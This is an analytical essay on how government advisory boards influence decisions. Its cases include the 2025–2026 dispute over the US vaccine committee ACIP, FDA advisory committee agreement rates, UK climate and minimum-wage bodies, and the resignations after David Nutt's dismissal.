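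As the federal judge Murphy recounted in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Kennedy ordered the CDC on 27 May 2025 to stop recommending Covid vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children, and nobody consulted ACIP. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 ACIP members, and two days later he announced the first replacements. He had called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026). He also removed representatives of medical societies from ACIP's working groups, calling their organisations special interests.

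The new committee made three disputed changes in 2025:

- In June, it voted that flu vaccines should no longer contain thimerosal, a preservative.
- In September, it replaced the routine recommendation of Covid vaccines with individual decisions by patients and their clinicians.
- In December, it voted 8 to 3 to leave parents to decide on hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, if the mother had tested negative for the virus.

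The CDC put all three into its schedules, so the agreement rate on these votes was 100%. The newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, which welcomed the later court ruling, alleged in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* that evidence was used selectively at the committee's meetings and that CDC scientists could not present their own data.

The agreement rate is weak evidence of whether the new members influenced Kennedy, because he had changed Covid policy before he appointed them and his department made its largest change without them. In January 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for all children from 17 to 11. The heads of three other federal health agencies had advised the cut after a presidential order to compare the US schedule with those of other countries. The committee's main contribution may therefore have been legal,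 since its votes could change insurance and purchasing rules that Kennedy could not easily change by himself.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. The government argued that ACIP was a "purely advisory entity" and that the CDC could change the schedule without it. On 16 March 2026, Judge Murphy found that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He held that the CDC must at least consider ACIP's advice before changing the schedule, because the laws that mention ACIP would otherwise be pointless, but he did not say that the CDC must follow the advice.

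Murphy also found that the new committee was probably not fairly balanced. Even on a generous reading, he wrote, only six of its 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Selection had traditionally taken about two years, with a broad call for candidates and a detailed review, but Kennedy's first appointments had taken less than four months. Murphy suspended 13 appointments and every vote the new committee had taken.

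The judge could enforce the balance rule partly because the sponsor's own documents, ACIP's charter and membership plan, specified what expertise the members should have. In December 2025, federal regulations stopped requiring advisory committees to have such a plan, so a future court may have less to judge a sponsor by.

The ruling is preliminary, and its critics have a serious argument. In *How a Gaggle of Vaccine Trade Groups Got a Federal Judge*, an advocate's attack on the decision, Jaffe (2026) points out that the CDC's own procedures let the director "adopt or reject" ACIP's recommendations, and says no earlier case had required the director to consult the committee. The plaintiffs also had to make two arguments that were in tension. They told the court that ACIP "remains a primarily advisory body", as the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) records, in order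 to stay within the 1972 Act, but they had to stress how much followed from its advice to show harm.

The government appealed in April. At the hearing, one appeals judge said he couldn't tell what authority the order suspending the appointments was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. A government lawyer told the judges that Kennedy wanted the committee back at work but expected another lawsuit over any new members, according to tdefender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*, published by a group that has tried to join the case. The judges did not rule that day.

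In late 2026 the committee was still frozen, and Kennedy had seated no replacements. His department was accepting nominations until 31 December. A new charter issued in June narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways to prevent disease, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

Others have tried to fill the gap. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule in August 2025, and Kennedy warned the same day that doctors who departed from the CDC's list would lose liability protection. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance that issued joint vaccine recommendations. A national association of insurers promised that its members would cover all ACIP-recommended vaccines until the end of 2027, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*.

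These substitutes can advise doctors, but they cannot trigger the federal coverage rules. In August 2026, regulators approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. ACIP could not recommend it, so private insurers did not have to pay for it, and one 63-year-old man with asthma was charged $40. A recommendation in December 2026 could make coverage mandatory from January 2028 for plans that follow the calendar year, but a recommendation a month later could delay that to January 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*.

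It is unclear whether Kennedy has lost control of the committee. The court suspended the committee's votes and the January schedule against his wishes, but a committee that cannot meet may suit him if he prefers fewer new recommendations. Experts told the Guardian that nothing prevented him from appointing members by the proper procedure, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*.

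### The tobacco industry's scientists and lawyers

American cigarette companies kept a respected advisory board but sent their most sensitive work elsewhere. In January 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, they advertised in hundreds of newspapers that they would pay for research into smoking and health. They promised an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". The organisation they founded later became the Council for Tobacco Research, and its Scientific Advisory Board reviewed grant applications.

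The board's members were established scientists, and most grants went to researchers at universities and hospitals. This gave the companies credibility but also kept them from dictating the findings. They could still steer the research through the mandate, and the council spent much of its money on the basic biology of disease, which was unlikely to settle whether cigarettes were dangerous. Even so, when Cummings and colleagues surveyed the council's grantees for a 1991 article in the *American Journal of Public Health*, the great majority of those who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases.

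Some of the research was unwelcome. In the early 1970s, Freddy Homburger found cancer of the larynx in hamsters that had breathed cigarette smoke. He later said that the council had turned his grant into a contract so that it could control publication, and that its representatives had pressed him not to call the growths cancer. He published the results in 1974.

From the 1960s, the companies' lawyers also chose "special projects", which the council funded without review by the Scientific Advisory Board. In a 1995 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* based on internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, Bero and colleagues found that lawyers had selected projects for their value in lawsuits and political disputes. According to notes from a 1981 meeting of industry lawyers, quoted by a federal judge in *Haines v. Liggett Group* (1992), the lawyers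 sorted proposals by whether the council's scientific director liked them. Those he liked became council special projects, and the rest became lawyers' special projects.

The Scientific Advisory Board could therefore approve research that embarrassed the companies, but it could not stop them from paying for more convenient work or continuing to deny the danger in public. This control worked for decades, but the lawyers' records later became evidence against the companies. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major companies had defrauded the public and that the council had been part of the scheme. The council had already closed under the industry's 1998 settlements with American states.

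### The limit on control

A sponsor that replaces a board's members can get the vote it wants but destroy the authority that made the vote useful. Like the captive board in the earlier example, Kennedy's appointees had trouble convincing doctors and states, many of which looked to other advisers. The appointees did not inherit the old members' reputations. Dismissed advisers can also keep their authority and advise independently, as members of the EPA's air-pollution panel and the British drugs adviser David Nutt did.

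This limit is weaker when a board's advice has legal force. An insurer must cover a vaccine that ACIP has properly recommended even if the insurer distrusts the members' judgment, so a sponsor can benefit from controlling a board that persuades nobody. The main restraint is then a court willing to ask whether the board still meets the conditions on which the law relies.

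## When published advice changes government decisions

Votes by the US vaccine advisers trigger insurance coverage, but few boards have that power. Most can change a government's decision only by publicly answering a question before the government decides. Researchers have studied this most closely for the committees that advise the US drug regulator, though even there it is much easier to count how often the regulator agreed with a committee than how often a committee changed the regulator's decision.

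### From question to decision

Usually, a government body refers a question to the board and gives the members the evidence, often with its own staff's assessment. The members question officials and outside witnesses, then vote or write a report explaining their reasons. The government considers that record when it decides, and anyone can compare the decision with the advice.

An advisory board can change a government's decision only if the government refers the question before making up its mind. Officials may then find a flaw while preparing the file, or a board member may notice one that they missed. If the board publishes a refusal, that also makes its advice harder to override.

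The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States. When it consults a committee about a new drug, it typically livestreams the meeting and later publishes a full transcript. About a dozen outside medical experts usually attend, along with at least one patient or consumer representative and an industry representative who cannot vote, according to *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, an article by the advocacy group Stop Cancer Fund. The members spend about three hours on questions, discussion and a vote, which the FDA doesn't have to follow.

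### How often the FDA follows its committees

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, collected the minutes of all 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021 and compared the committees' votes with what the FDA later did. The FDA's action matched the vote in 262 of the 298 cases where a comparison was possible (88%).

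Most of these votes were on whether to approve a new drug. The table shows the results for new drugs one year after the vote and at the end of the study. The end-of-study count leaves out eight votes that the same committee replaced with a new vote on the drug.

| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a favourable vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
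| Not approved after an unfavourable vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Overall agreement | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter than its advisers | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

The overall agreement rate hardly changed between the two dates, but the direction of the disagreements reversed. After one year, most disagreements were over drugs that a committee had voted for and the FDA had not yet approved. By 2022, the FDA had approved nearly all of those drugs, along with a third of the drugs that committees had voted against.

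This reversal explains an apparent conflict with an earlier study. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, including meetings on medical devices. They found that the FDA acted against the advice 22% of the time and was stricter than its advisers in 75% of those cases. But they judged each case within about a year. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reported that of the 48 new products the FDA had turned down after a favourable vote, 29 later won approval.

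When the FDA approved a drug after an unfavourable vote, it was not necessarily overriding its advisers, because new evidence may have emerged since the vote. The median delay before approval was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a favourable vote, although the FDA approved eight of the drugs within a year. But it rarely asked the committee to reconsider. It held a second vote on only eight drugs, and in six of those cases the committee changed its answer from no to yes. In two other cases, the FDA approved the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib before clinical trial results were available, although its advisers had voted to wait for them.

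The two studies also differ on safety measures, such as adding a warning to a label or withdrawing a drug. Zhang and colleagues counted 13 disagreements in 27 meetings, and in 12 of the 13 the FDA still had not taken the step its advisers wanted after a year. Daval and colleagues found only three disagreements in 26 cases. Their longer follow-up gave the FDA more time to act, which probably explains part of the gap. In both studies, the FDA was slower than its advisers to approve products and to restrict them.

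Neither study captures everything members said. Zhang told Brennan that reducing each meeting to a single question missed the hesitation members expressed when they voted. An FDA official watching the meeting might learn more from a member's reluctant yes vote than from the final count.

### Why agreement overstates influence

Some agreement would occur by chance. Of the new drugs in the first column of the table, committees favoured 69% and the FDA approved 63% within a year. If the FDA's decisions were unrelated to the votes, the two would still have matched about 55% of the time. The actual rate of 86% is far higher, so the votes and decisions are related.

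The committee and the FDA may agree because they read the same evidence. Suppose the committee and the FDA's reviewers never speak to each other, and each group chooses the option that the evidence supports 94% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree in about 89% of cases (0.94² + 0.06²), roughly the rate that Daval and colleagues observed, even though the committee has no influence. If a misleading trial can fool both groups at once, they will agree even more often.

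The FDA shares its own reviewers' views with advisory committee members in briefing documents before they meet. In documents published in July 2026, it argued that a trial of deramiocel, a cell therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, had missed its main goals. The committee then voted 9 to 3 against approval, and the FDA rejected the therapy later that year, according to BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*.

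The case counts as an agreement, but the vote may not have affected the decision. The FDA had already rejected deramiocel in 2025, after an official reportedly cancelled a planned committee meeting. When it rejected the therapy again, it also cited data integrity problems, based on its own inspection. The manufacturer, Capricor, disputes those findings, and its chief executive said the FDA had never given the therapy a fair hearing, according to BioSpace's *Capricor CEO says FDA never gave DMD cell therapy a ‘fair shake’*.

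Studies of the size of the vote have similar limits. Lavertu and Weimer (2011), in *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, used approval data from 1997 to 2006 and found that a larger share of yes votes was associated with a higher chance of approval and a faster decision. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the FDA disagreed with its committees more often when they were divided. A united committee may be harder to override, but a drug with excellent evidence would also win united support and quick approval even if the FDA ignored the vote.

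There is better evidence that committees produce information the FDA would otherwise lack. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) used transcripts and voting records from 2007 to 2020 to model how members learn from the answers they receive. They estimated that cutting discussion time would usually make recommendations much less accurate, so the meetings add information to the written file. The accuracy estimates depend on the model's assumptions and vary widely. Seven of the 15 committees had more than an 80% chance of reaching a correct recommendation, while four had less than a 50% chance. Canen and Iaryczower attributed the poor results almost entirely to members' preferences, such as greater fear of approving a bad drug, rather than to poor information.

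An override can also show that advice matters, if it harms the sponsor. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, despite its advisory committee's nearly unanimous vote against it. The decision damaged the FDA's reputation, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. The vote probably contributed to the backlash, though the weak evidence for the drug would have attracted critics anyway.

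### How the FDA used its committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA can avoid both a committee's advice and the consequences of overriding it by not consulting the committee. Its human drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. According to earlier research that Daval and colleagues cite, the share of new drugs that went before a committee fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. If committees changed one in ten of the decisions referred to them, they would have affected about 5% of new drugs in 2010 and 0.6% in 2021, but the agreement rate would not show this decline.

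The decline became steeper in 2025. The FDA's committees held 38 meetings in total in 2024 but only 11 between January and early November 2025, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said in September that he wanted to stop holding meetings on individual drugs. "I don't think they're needed," he said, though he later appeared to back away from this. The FDA also held "expert panels" on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone treatment for menopause, which medical experts criticised as one-sided.

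The FDA also acted against its committees' votes more often in 2025, doing so in three of seven cases, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Two of the three were approvals after unfavourable votes. Seven cases are too few to establish a new pattern, since there would be about a 9% chance of at least three disagreements even if the underlying rate were still 16%.

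A senior FDA official, explaining why the agency consulted its committees less, said that the meetings were slow and expensive, that some members arrived unprepared, and that companies put great effort into choosing the public speakers, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review*. The complaint about speakers may be fair, but Zhang and colleagues found no link between speakers' statements and disagreement between the FDA and its committees. Poor preparation is a reason to run meetings better. It would justify abolishing them only if the FDA had an equally open way to test its own judgment.

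The FDA resumed its advisory committee meetings on drugs on 30 April 2026, after a nine-month gap. Its cancer advisers voted 6 to 3 against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant and 7 to 1 for a new use of the company's drug Truqap, according to McKenzie's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*.

In July, another panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids, despite little good evidence that they were safe or effective. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) described the vote as a victory for Kennedy, the health secretary. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting. If the FDA follows the panel, the agreement rate will rise, but the vote is poor evidence of independent influence, given those concerns and the benefit to Kennedy.

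On 30 September 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new scientific members and consumer representatives and called its committees a cornerstone of its work. The search could revive the committees or allow the administration to fill them with its supporters. The appointments, and the questions the FDA then refers to the committees, will be better evidence of which is happening than the announcement.

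### Sponsors that must answer

Some governments have accepted a duty to respond to their boards, which makes it visible when they override the advice. British law also requires ministers to consult the Climate Change Committee before they set certain climate targets, so they can't avoid advice by not asking for it, as the FDA has.

The Low Pay Commission recommends minimum wage rates to the UK government. It has nine members: three from a trade union background, three from an employer background and three independents, including the chair. If ministers reject a recommendation on a matter they referred to the commission, they must give Parliament their reasons. Governments have accepted most of its recommended rates.

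William Brown, a former commissioner, described in *The Process of Fixing the British National Minimum Wage, 1997–2007* (2009) how members combined research with negotiation. It was hard for a minister to attack a rate that both unions and employers had accepted. Members knew this, but they may also have avoided rates that ministers would refuse, so the government's frequent acceptance of their advice may partly reflect their caution.

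In its first report, in 1998, Britain's Low Pay Commission recommended paying 21-year-olds the full adult minimum wage. The government refused, but the commission kept raising the issue, and ministers adopted the change in 2010. In 2015 the chancellor, George Osborne, announced a much higher minimum for workers aged 25 and over, which the commission had not proposed, and asked it to advise on how quickly to reach his target. The government had made the largest decision itself, but the commission's advice on the pace could still matter. In 2020, during the pandemic, it recommended a smaller rise than was needed to stay on course for the target, and the government agreed.

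The Climate Change Committee advises the UK government on carbon budgets, which are legal limits on emissions over five-year periods. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to publish its reasons if it sets a different limit from the one the committee recommended, and to respond each year to the committee's progress report. The government set each of the first six budgets at the recommended level.

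The fourth budget is the best evidence that the committee changed a decision. In 2011 the Treasury and the business department resisted the limit the committee recommended. The cabinet accepted the limit but promised to review it. The Act allowed the government to loosen the budget only if circumstances had changed significantly and it had first taken the committee's advice. The committee found no such change, and in 2014 the government kept the limit. The climate department also supported a strict limit, so the committee was not acting alone, but its advice gave the department an argument that opponents had to answer publicly.

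*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examined how members of Parliament used the committee's work and found that politicians from different parties treated it as a trusted source. This is better evidence that the committee influenced debate, an effect close to what Weiss called enlightenment, than that it influenced policy. Politicians also cite experts to support what they already want.

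The committee has had more success with targets than with the measures needed to meet them. In 2024 it judged that credible plans covered only a third of the emission cuts required for the UK's 2030 target. A minister can accept a distant limit and risk little right away, while new rules on heating or farming affect voters at once. The duty to respond may also last only as long as the Act behind it, which the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal if her party won power.

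Fiscal councils are independent bodies that check governments' budgets and economic forecasts. Many judge whether a budget follows the rules but do not advise on taxes or spending, so they are only partly comparable with advisory boards. Since 2013, euro-area governments have had to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. Many of these governments must also comply with their council's assessment or explain publicly why they will not.

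Beetsma and colleagues (2019), in *Independent fiscal councils*, found that countries with fiscal councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied better with fiscal rules. Debrun and Kinda (2017), in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, found that better budget results were associated with particular features of a council, such as legal independence and a role in preparing or assessing forecasts, and that having a council was not enough by itself.

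Governments have also avoided or weakened their councils. In 2010, after Hungary's fiscal council criticised the government's plans, the governing party took away its staff and most of its budget. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, although the Office had offered to produce one. Government bond prices fell sharply, partly because of the missing forecast, and forced sales by pension funds made the fall much worse. Ministers reversed most of the tax cuts within weeks. Parliament later passed a law to prevent governments from announcing major tax or spending measures without a forecast.

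### Separating effect from selection

A government that already plans to control its deficit has little to fear from a fiscal council and may create one to prove its intentions. Its budgets will then look better than those of governments without councils, even if the council does nothing. Councils with strong powers may look effective for the same reason, since a government that intends to comply risks little by granting them. Selection can also have the opposite effect. If lenders press governments with chronic deficits to accept councils, councils will be associated with bad budgets.

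This problem is smaller when the sponsor did not choose the board. European law forced some reluctant governments to create councils, but new fiscal rules and the recovery from a debt crisis came at the same time, so researchers cannot easily isolate the councils' effect. Changes of government also give boards sponsors that did not choose them. A Labour government created the Climate Change Committee, and Conservative prime ministers later accepted its recommended budgets, but most Conservatives had also voted for the Act that created it, so the new sponsors were not hostile.

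Nobody knows what minimum wage rates ministers would have chosen without the Low Pay Commission's advice. Process-tracing, which reconstructs how a decision was made, avoids much of this problem. The fourth carbon budget is therefore stronger evidence of influence than most of the Commission's rates that ministers accepted.

### Commissions formed after crises

Temporary commissions have no continuing right to a government response. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Jordan Tama (2011) disputed the common view that they are a way to avoid acting on a problem. He compared several dozen US national security commissions formed since the early 1980s, using statistics, interviews and case studies, and found that commissions were more likely to bring about reform if they followed a crisis and had a narrow mandate.

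Tama argued that a crisis creates demand for change but does not determine what the change will be. Politicians from both parties want to act and need a proposal they can defend. A respected bipartisan commission can supply one if its members agree unanimously. A narrow mandate makes unanimity easier and gives opponents fewer reasons to organise.

The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 offers some evidence that a commission can help bring about reform that a crisis alone would not. A joint inquiry by two congressional committees recommended a new head of national intelligence in December 2002, but Congress did not create the post. The 9/11 Commission recommended a similar one in July 2004, and it became law five months later. The attacks preceded both reports, so they cannot explain why Congress acted only after the second. The commission's public standing and pressure from victims'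 families probably do, although the 2004 election and the intelligence failures over Iraq also helped. Congress gave the new director less power than the commission had wanted.

A crisis does not guarantee that a government will follow published advice. In December 2006, the bipartisan Iraq Study Group suggested that most US combat brigades could leave Iraq by early 2008. President Bush instead sent more troops the following month. The group had a broad mandate, and Bush had strong views and direct control over the decision.

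The narrow-mandate result is also hard to interpret, because commissions with small tasks may succeed by asking for little. Weiss similarly thought that research most often settles low-level decisions. A commission that secures a new airport security procedure has a better adoption record than one that fails to reorganise the government, but its success may matter less.

In *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes*, Amy Zegart (2004) argued against judging all commissions by whether officials adopt their advice, because presidents use them for several purposes. Some commissions build public support for a plan, some give officials new information, and some help opposing groups reach a compromise. If a commission wins support for a bill that would otherwise have failed, it has influenced policy even if the president had already written the bill.

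The US commission on Social Security, which reported in 1983, added little new information but allowed both parties to take an unpopular step together. Leaders of both parties feared being blamed for cutting pensions or raising taxes. A small group negotiated much of the compromise in private, outside the commission's formal meetings, and the commission then endorsed it. Congress passed the main measures within months.

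### Which conditions matter most

No researcher has assigned boards to governments at random, so the evidence for every condition below comes from comparisons or case studies. The ratings cover whether each condition increases a board's influence, not just how often government decisions match its advice.

| Condition | Best support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The government must seek advice before deciding | The fourth carbon budget, and the fall in FDA meetings where consultation is optional | Moderate, from a few cases |
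| The government must publish reasons for an override | The UK's climate and pay bodies, and studies of fiscal councils | Moderate for debate and forecasts, weak for policy |
| The members agree with each other | Fewer FDA disagreements after united votes, and the record of bipartisan commissions | Weak to moderate, because easy questions also produce unity |
| A crisis has created demand for action | Tama's comparison and the creation of the intelligence post | Moderate, though the crisis itself causes some of the change |
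| The mandate is narrow | Tama's comparison | Moderate for adoption, weak for important decisions |
| Powerful people inside the government already want the advice | The fourth carbon budget and the Social Security deal | Weak to moderate, since few cases have good records |

Some of these conditions conflict. A government can raise the share of a board's recommendations it adopts by asking narrower questions, but it may then exclude the board from the most important decision, as Osborne did with the minimum wage. A duty to seek advice helps only if it covers that decision.

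## What advisers can do by resigning or after dismissal

When a sponsor rejects published advice, a board's members can keep arguing or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed that choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation or no longer buying its product, and voice means staying and trying to change the organisation.

Hirschman thought that the option of leaving an organisation could strengthen criticism from within or destroy it. Managers take a complaint more seriously if the person complaining might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because the customers who would have protested loudest had moved their goods to the roads and public money covered the railway's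 losses. A sponsor is in a similar position when its sternest advisers resign one at a time, since the board continues without them.

Hirschman also warned about dissenters who stay. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued within Lyndon Johnson's government against escalating the Vietnam War. James Thomson, a former White House official, described how Ball's colleagues turned him into their in-house devil's advocate. They invited him to state his objections, felt that they had heard both sides, and escalated anyway. Hirschman argued that a dissenter with an official role becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount his objections before he makes them. They also stop expecting him to resign. Similarly, in Calvert's model, a friendly adviser's objection is informative only because it is rare.

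### When a threat to resign works

A resignation makes overriding the board more damaging to the sponsor because it attracts attention and may leave a board that nobody trusts. The threat to resign is strongest when members make it together, since a sponsor would struggle to blame eight resignations on a personal quarrel. For the threat to work, members also need to be hard to replace, either because few people have their expertise or because the law requires the board to include it. They must also be free to speak after they leave, which a confidentiality agreement or dependence on the sponsor's grants can prevent.

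Finally, the sponsor must still be able to reverse its decision. Most of the ethics advisers to Axon, a police-equipment firm, resigned in 2022 while the armed drone they opposed was still only a plan.

An invented example shows why the timing of a resignation matters. Suppose a board can expect to change four ordinary decisions over the next few years if its members stay, and the sponsor has just overridden it on a decision as important as ten ordinary ones. If all the members resign, they give up the four, so resigning makes sense only if it has more than a 40% chance of reversing the large decision. If the sponsor has already signed the contracts and the chance is 5%, the members lose far more than they can expect to gain. A sponsor that understands this has little reason to believe a threat to resign.

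A smaller chance of reversal can justify resigning if members keep some influence from outside. If they could still change two ordinary decisions as independent critics, resigning would reduce the number they change by only two, and a 20% chance of reversal would justify it.

### The case for staying

When members resign, the sponsor often replaces them with people it prefers. A sponsor that must by law consult the board can consult whoever remains. Members who stay can still see documents, question officials and object to the next plan, which may matter more than the one they failed to stop. An adviser who leaves also still has to live with the results of a bad public policy. Hirschman thought that if a government can do enormous damage, it may be worth having some sensible people inside when a crisis comes, even if they look spineless until then.

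Difficulty in leaving can also make people speak up. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa argues that limited opportunities for exit can encourage collective action, and disputes the idea that power comes only from being able to leave easily. For example, a country usually has only one official drugs council. A specialist who leaves it has no equivalent seat to move to, so she has good reason to organise her colleagues before resigning.

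The argument that advisers should stay to moderate a sponsor can justify staying through anything, because the worse the sponsor behaves, the more it seems to need a moderate adviser. Advisers are also poor judges of their own importance. Members can test the argument by recording which decisions they have changed. If they can't name one after several years, they have little influence to lose by resigning.

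### The dismissal of David Nutt

Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises ministers on the harm drugs do. The law puts illegal drugs into classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for class A, and ministers must consult the council before changing a drug's class. In 2008 the council advised leaving cannabis in class C, but Gordon Brown's government moved it to class B in January 2009. The next month the council advised moving ecstasy from class A to class B, and the government refused.

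The council's chairman, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, criticised these decisions in public, and the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, reprimanded him. In July 2009 he gave a lecture on drug harms at King's College London. The research centre that had invited him published an edited version in late October (Garside, *Open letter to the Home Secretary*). Nutt had said that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). On 30 October Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, said he had lost confidence in Nutt's advice and asked him to resign.

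Johnson argued that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. That is a reasonable rule for a civil servant, but Nutt was an unpaid academic whose value to the government depended on his independence. The government's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, agreed with Nutt that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol and tobacco, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Britain* (2009).

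Two members, Les King and Marion Walker, resigned that weekend. King said that Johnson had denied Nutt his right to free speech, according to The Times' *Scientists Quit Government Drugs Body Over David Nutt Sacking* (2009). The council then wrote to Johnson, and its 28 remaining members arranged to meet him on 10 November. After the meeting, Simon Campbell, Ian Ragan and John Marsden also resigned, according to a press report reposted by CannabisNI. The council could keep working because only five of its 30 members had left.

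Johnson did not reinstate Nutt or change any drug's class. But the government ordered an inquiry into how the council should operate (Corbyn, 2009, *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*), and in March 2010 it published new principles for all its scientific advisers. These confirmed that advisers could publish their research and speak to the media, and that ministers should explain publicly why they had rejected advice. The principles also stated that neither side should act to undermine "mutual trust", which critics feared would let a minister dismiss another adviser as Johnson had dismissed Nutt. The new principles were the clearest immediate effect of the dismissal and resignations, since the government had shown little sign of planning them before.

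Polly Taylor, the council's vet, resigned days after the principles appeared. The law then required the council to include someone with veterinary experience, so her departure raised doubts about whether it could properly advise on mephedrone, a stimulant ministers wanted to ban. The council still recommended a ban, which took effect in April. In 2011 Parliament removed the requirement for members from particular professions, which made future members easier to replace.

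Nutt founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs in January 2010 with a private donor's money, and several of those who had resigned joined him. That November, Nutt, King and Lawrence Phillips published a comparison of 20 drugs in the *Lancet*. Experts scored each drug on 16 kinds of harm to users and others. Alcohol was rated the most harmful, with 72 points out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55, while cannabis scored 20 and ecstasy 9. Other drug researchers objected that a single score mixes how dangerous a drug is with how many people use it. The comparison still reached a far larger audience than most of the council's reports.

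More than 15 years after Nutt's dismissal, cannabis was still in class B and ecstasy in class A. Ministers also banned khat and nitrous oxide against the council's advice, so the resignations had not deterred them from overriding it. In 2018 the government did allow specialists to prescribe some cannabis products, which Nutt had long supported, but this followed publicity about children with severe epilepsy and a review by the chief medical officer. Without evidence that Nutt's committee prompted the review, the change is better treated as a coincidence than as a result of its work.

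### The air-pollution panel that met without its sponsor

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air-quality standards every five years with help from the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. Larger panels of specialists have traditionally assisted the committee. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from its advisory committees, saying the grants compromised their independence. Critics replied that many leading academics depended on such grants, while scientists with industry funding could still serve. Federal courts ruled against the ban in 2020 and the EPA dropped it, but by then the committee had finished advising on fine particles.

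Fine particles known as PM2.5 are small enough to enter the lungs and are linked to heart disease and early death. On 10 October 2018 Pruitt's successor at the EPA, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded the panel helping to review the limit on PM2.5. The members learned of it from a press release, according to a letter 15 of them wrote that December (CASAC Particulate Matter Review Panel, *CASAC Review of EPA's Integrated Science Assessment (ISA) for Particulate Matter*, 2018). In April 2019 the official committee itself told Wheeler that its seven members did not have enough expertise for the task. He refused to restore the panel and instead formed a pool of consultants, according to NC State University.

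Exactly a year after the closure, 20 of the panel's 26 members met again, with logistical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The members favoured cutting the annual soot limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10. Their chairman, Christopher Frey, did not expect to persuade Wheeler. Frey told Reilly (2019), in *Panel touts tougher soot standards, hopes courts will help*, that they were writing for the public record because "the courts may have the last say".

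There was no immediate effect on policy. The official committee could not agree on whether to lower the limit, and in December 2020 Wheeler kept it at 12. States and other groups sued, but the court put the case on hold after Joe Biden became president and never ruled on that decision.

Biden ordered a review of the 2020 decision. In 2021 his EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the official committee and appointed a new one. The new chair, Lianne Sheppard, had served on the unofficial panel, and Frey took a senior science post at the EPA. Tony Cox, the previous chair, and another dismissed adviser sued, arguing that the new committee was unbalanced, and lost. The new committee unanimously advised lowering the limit, and a majority recommended 8 to 10. In March 2024 Regan set the limit at 9, as the federal appeals court in Washington recounted in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026).

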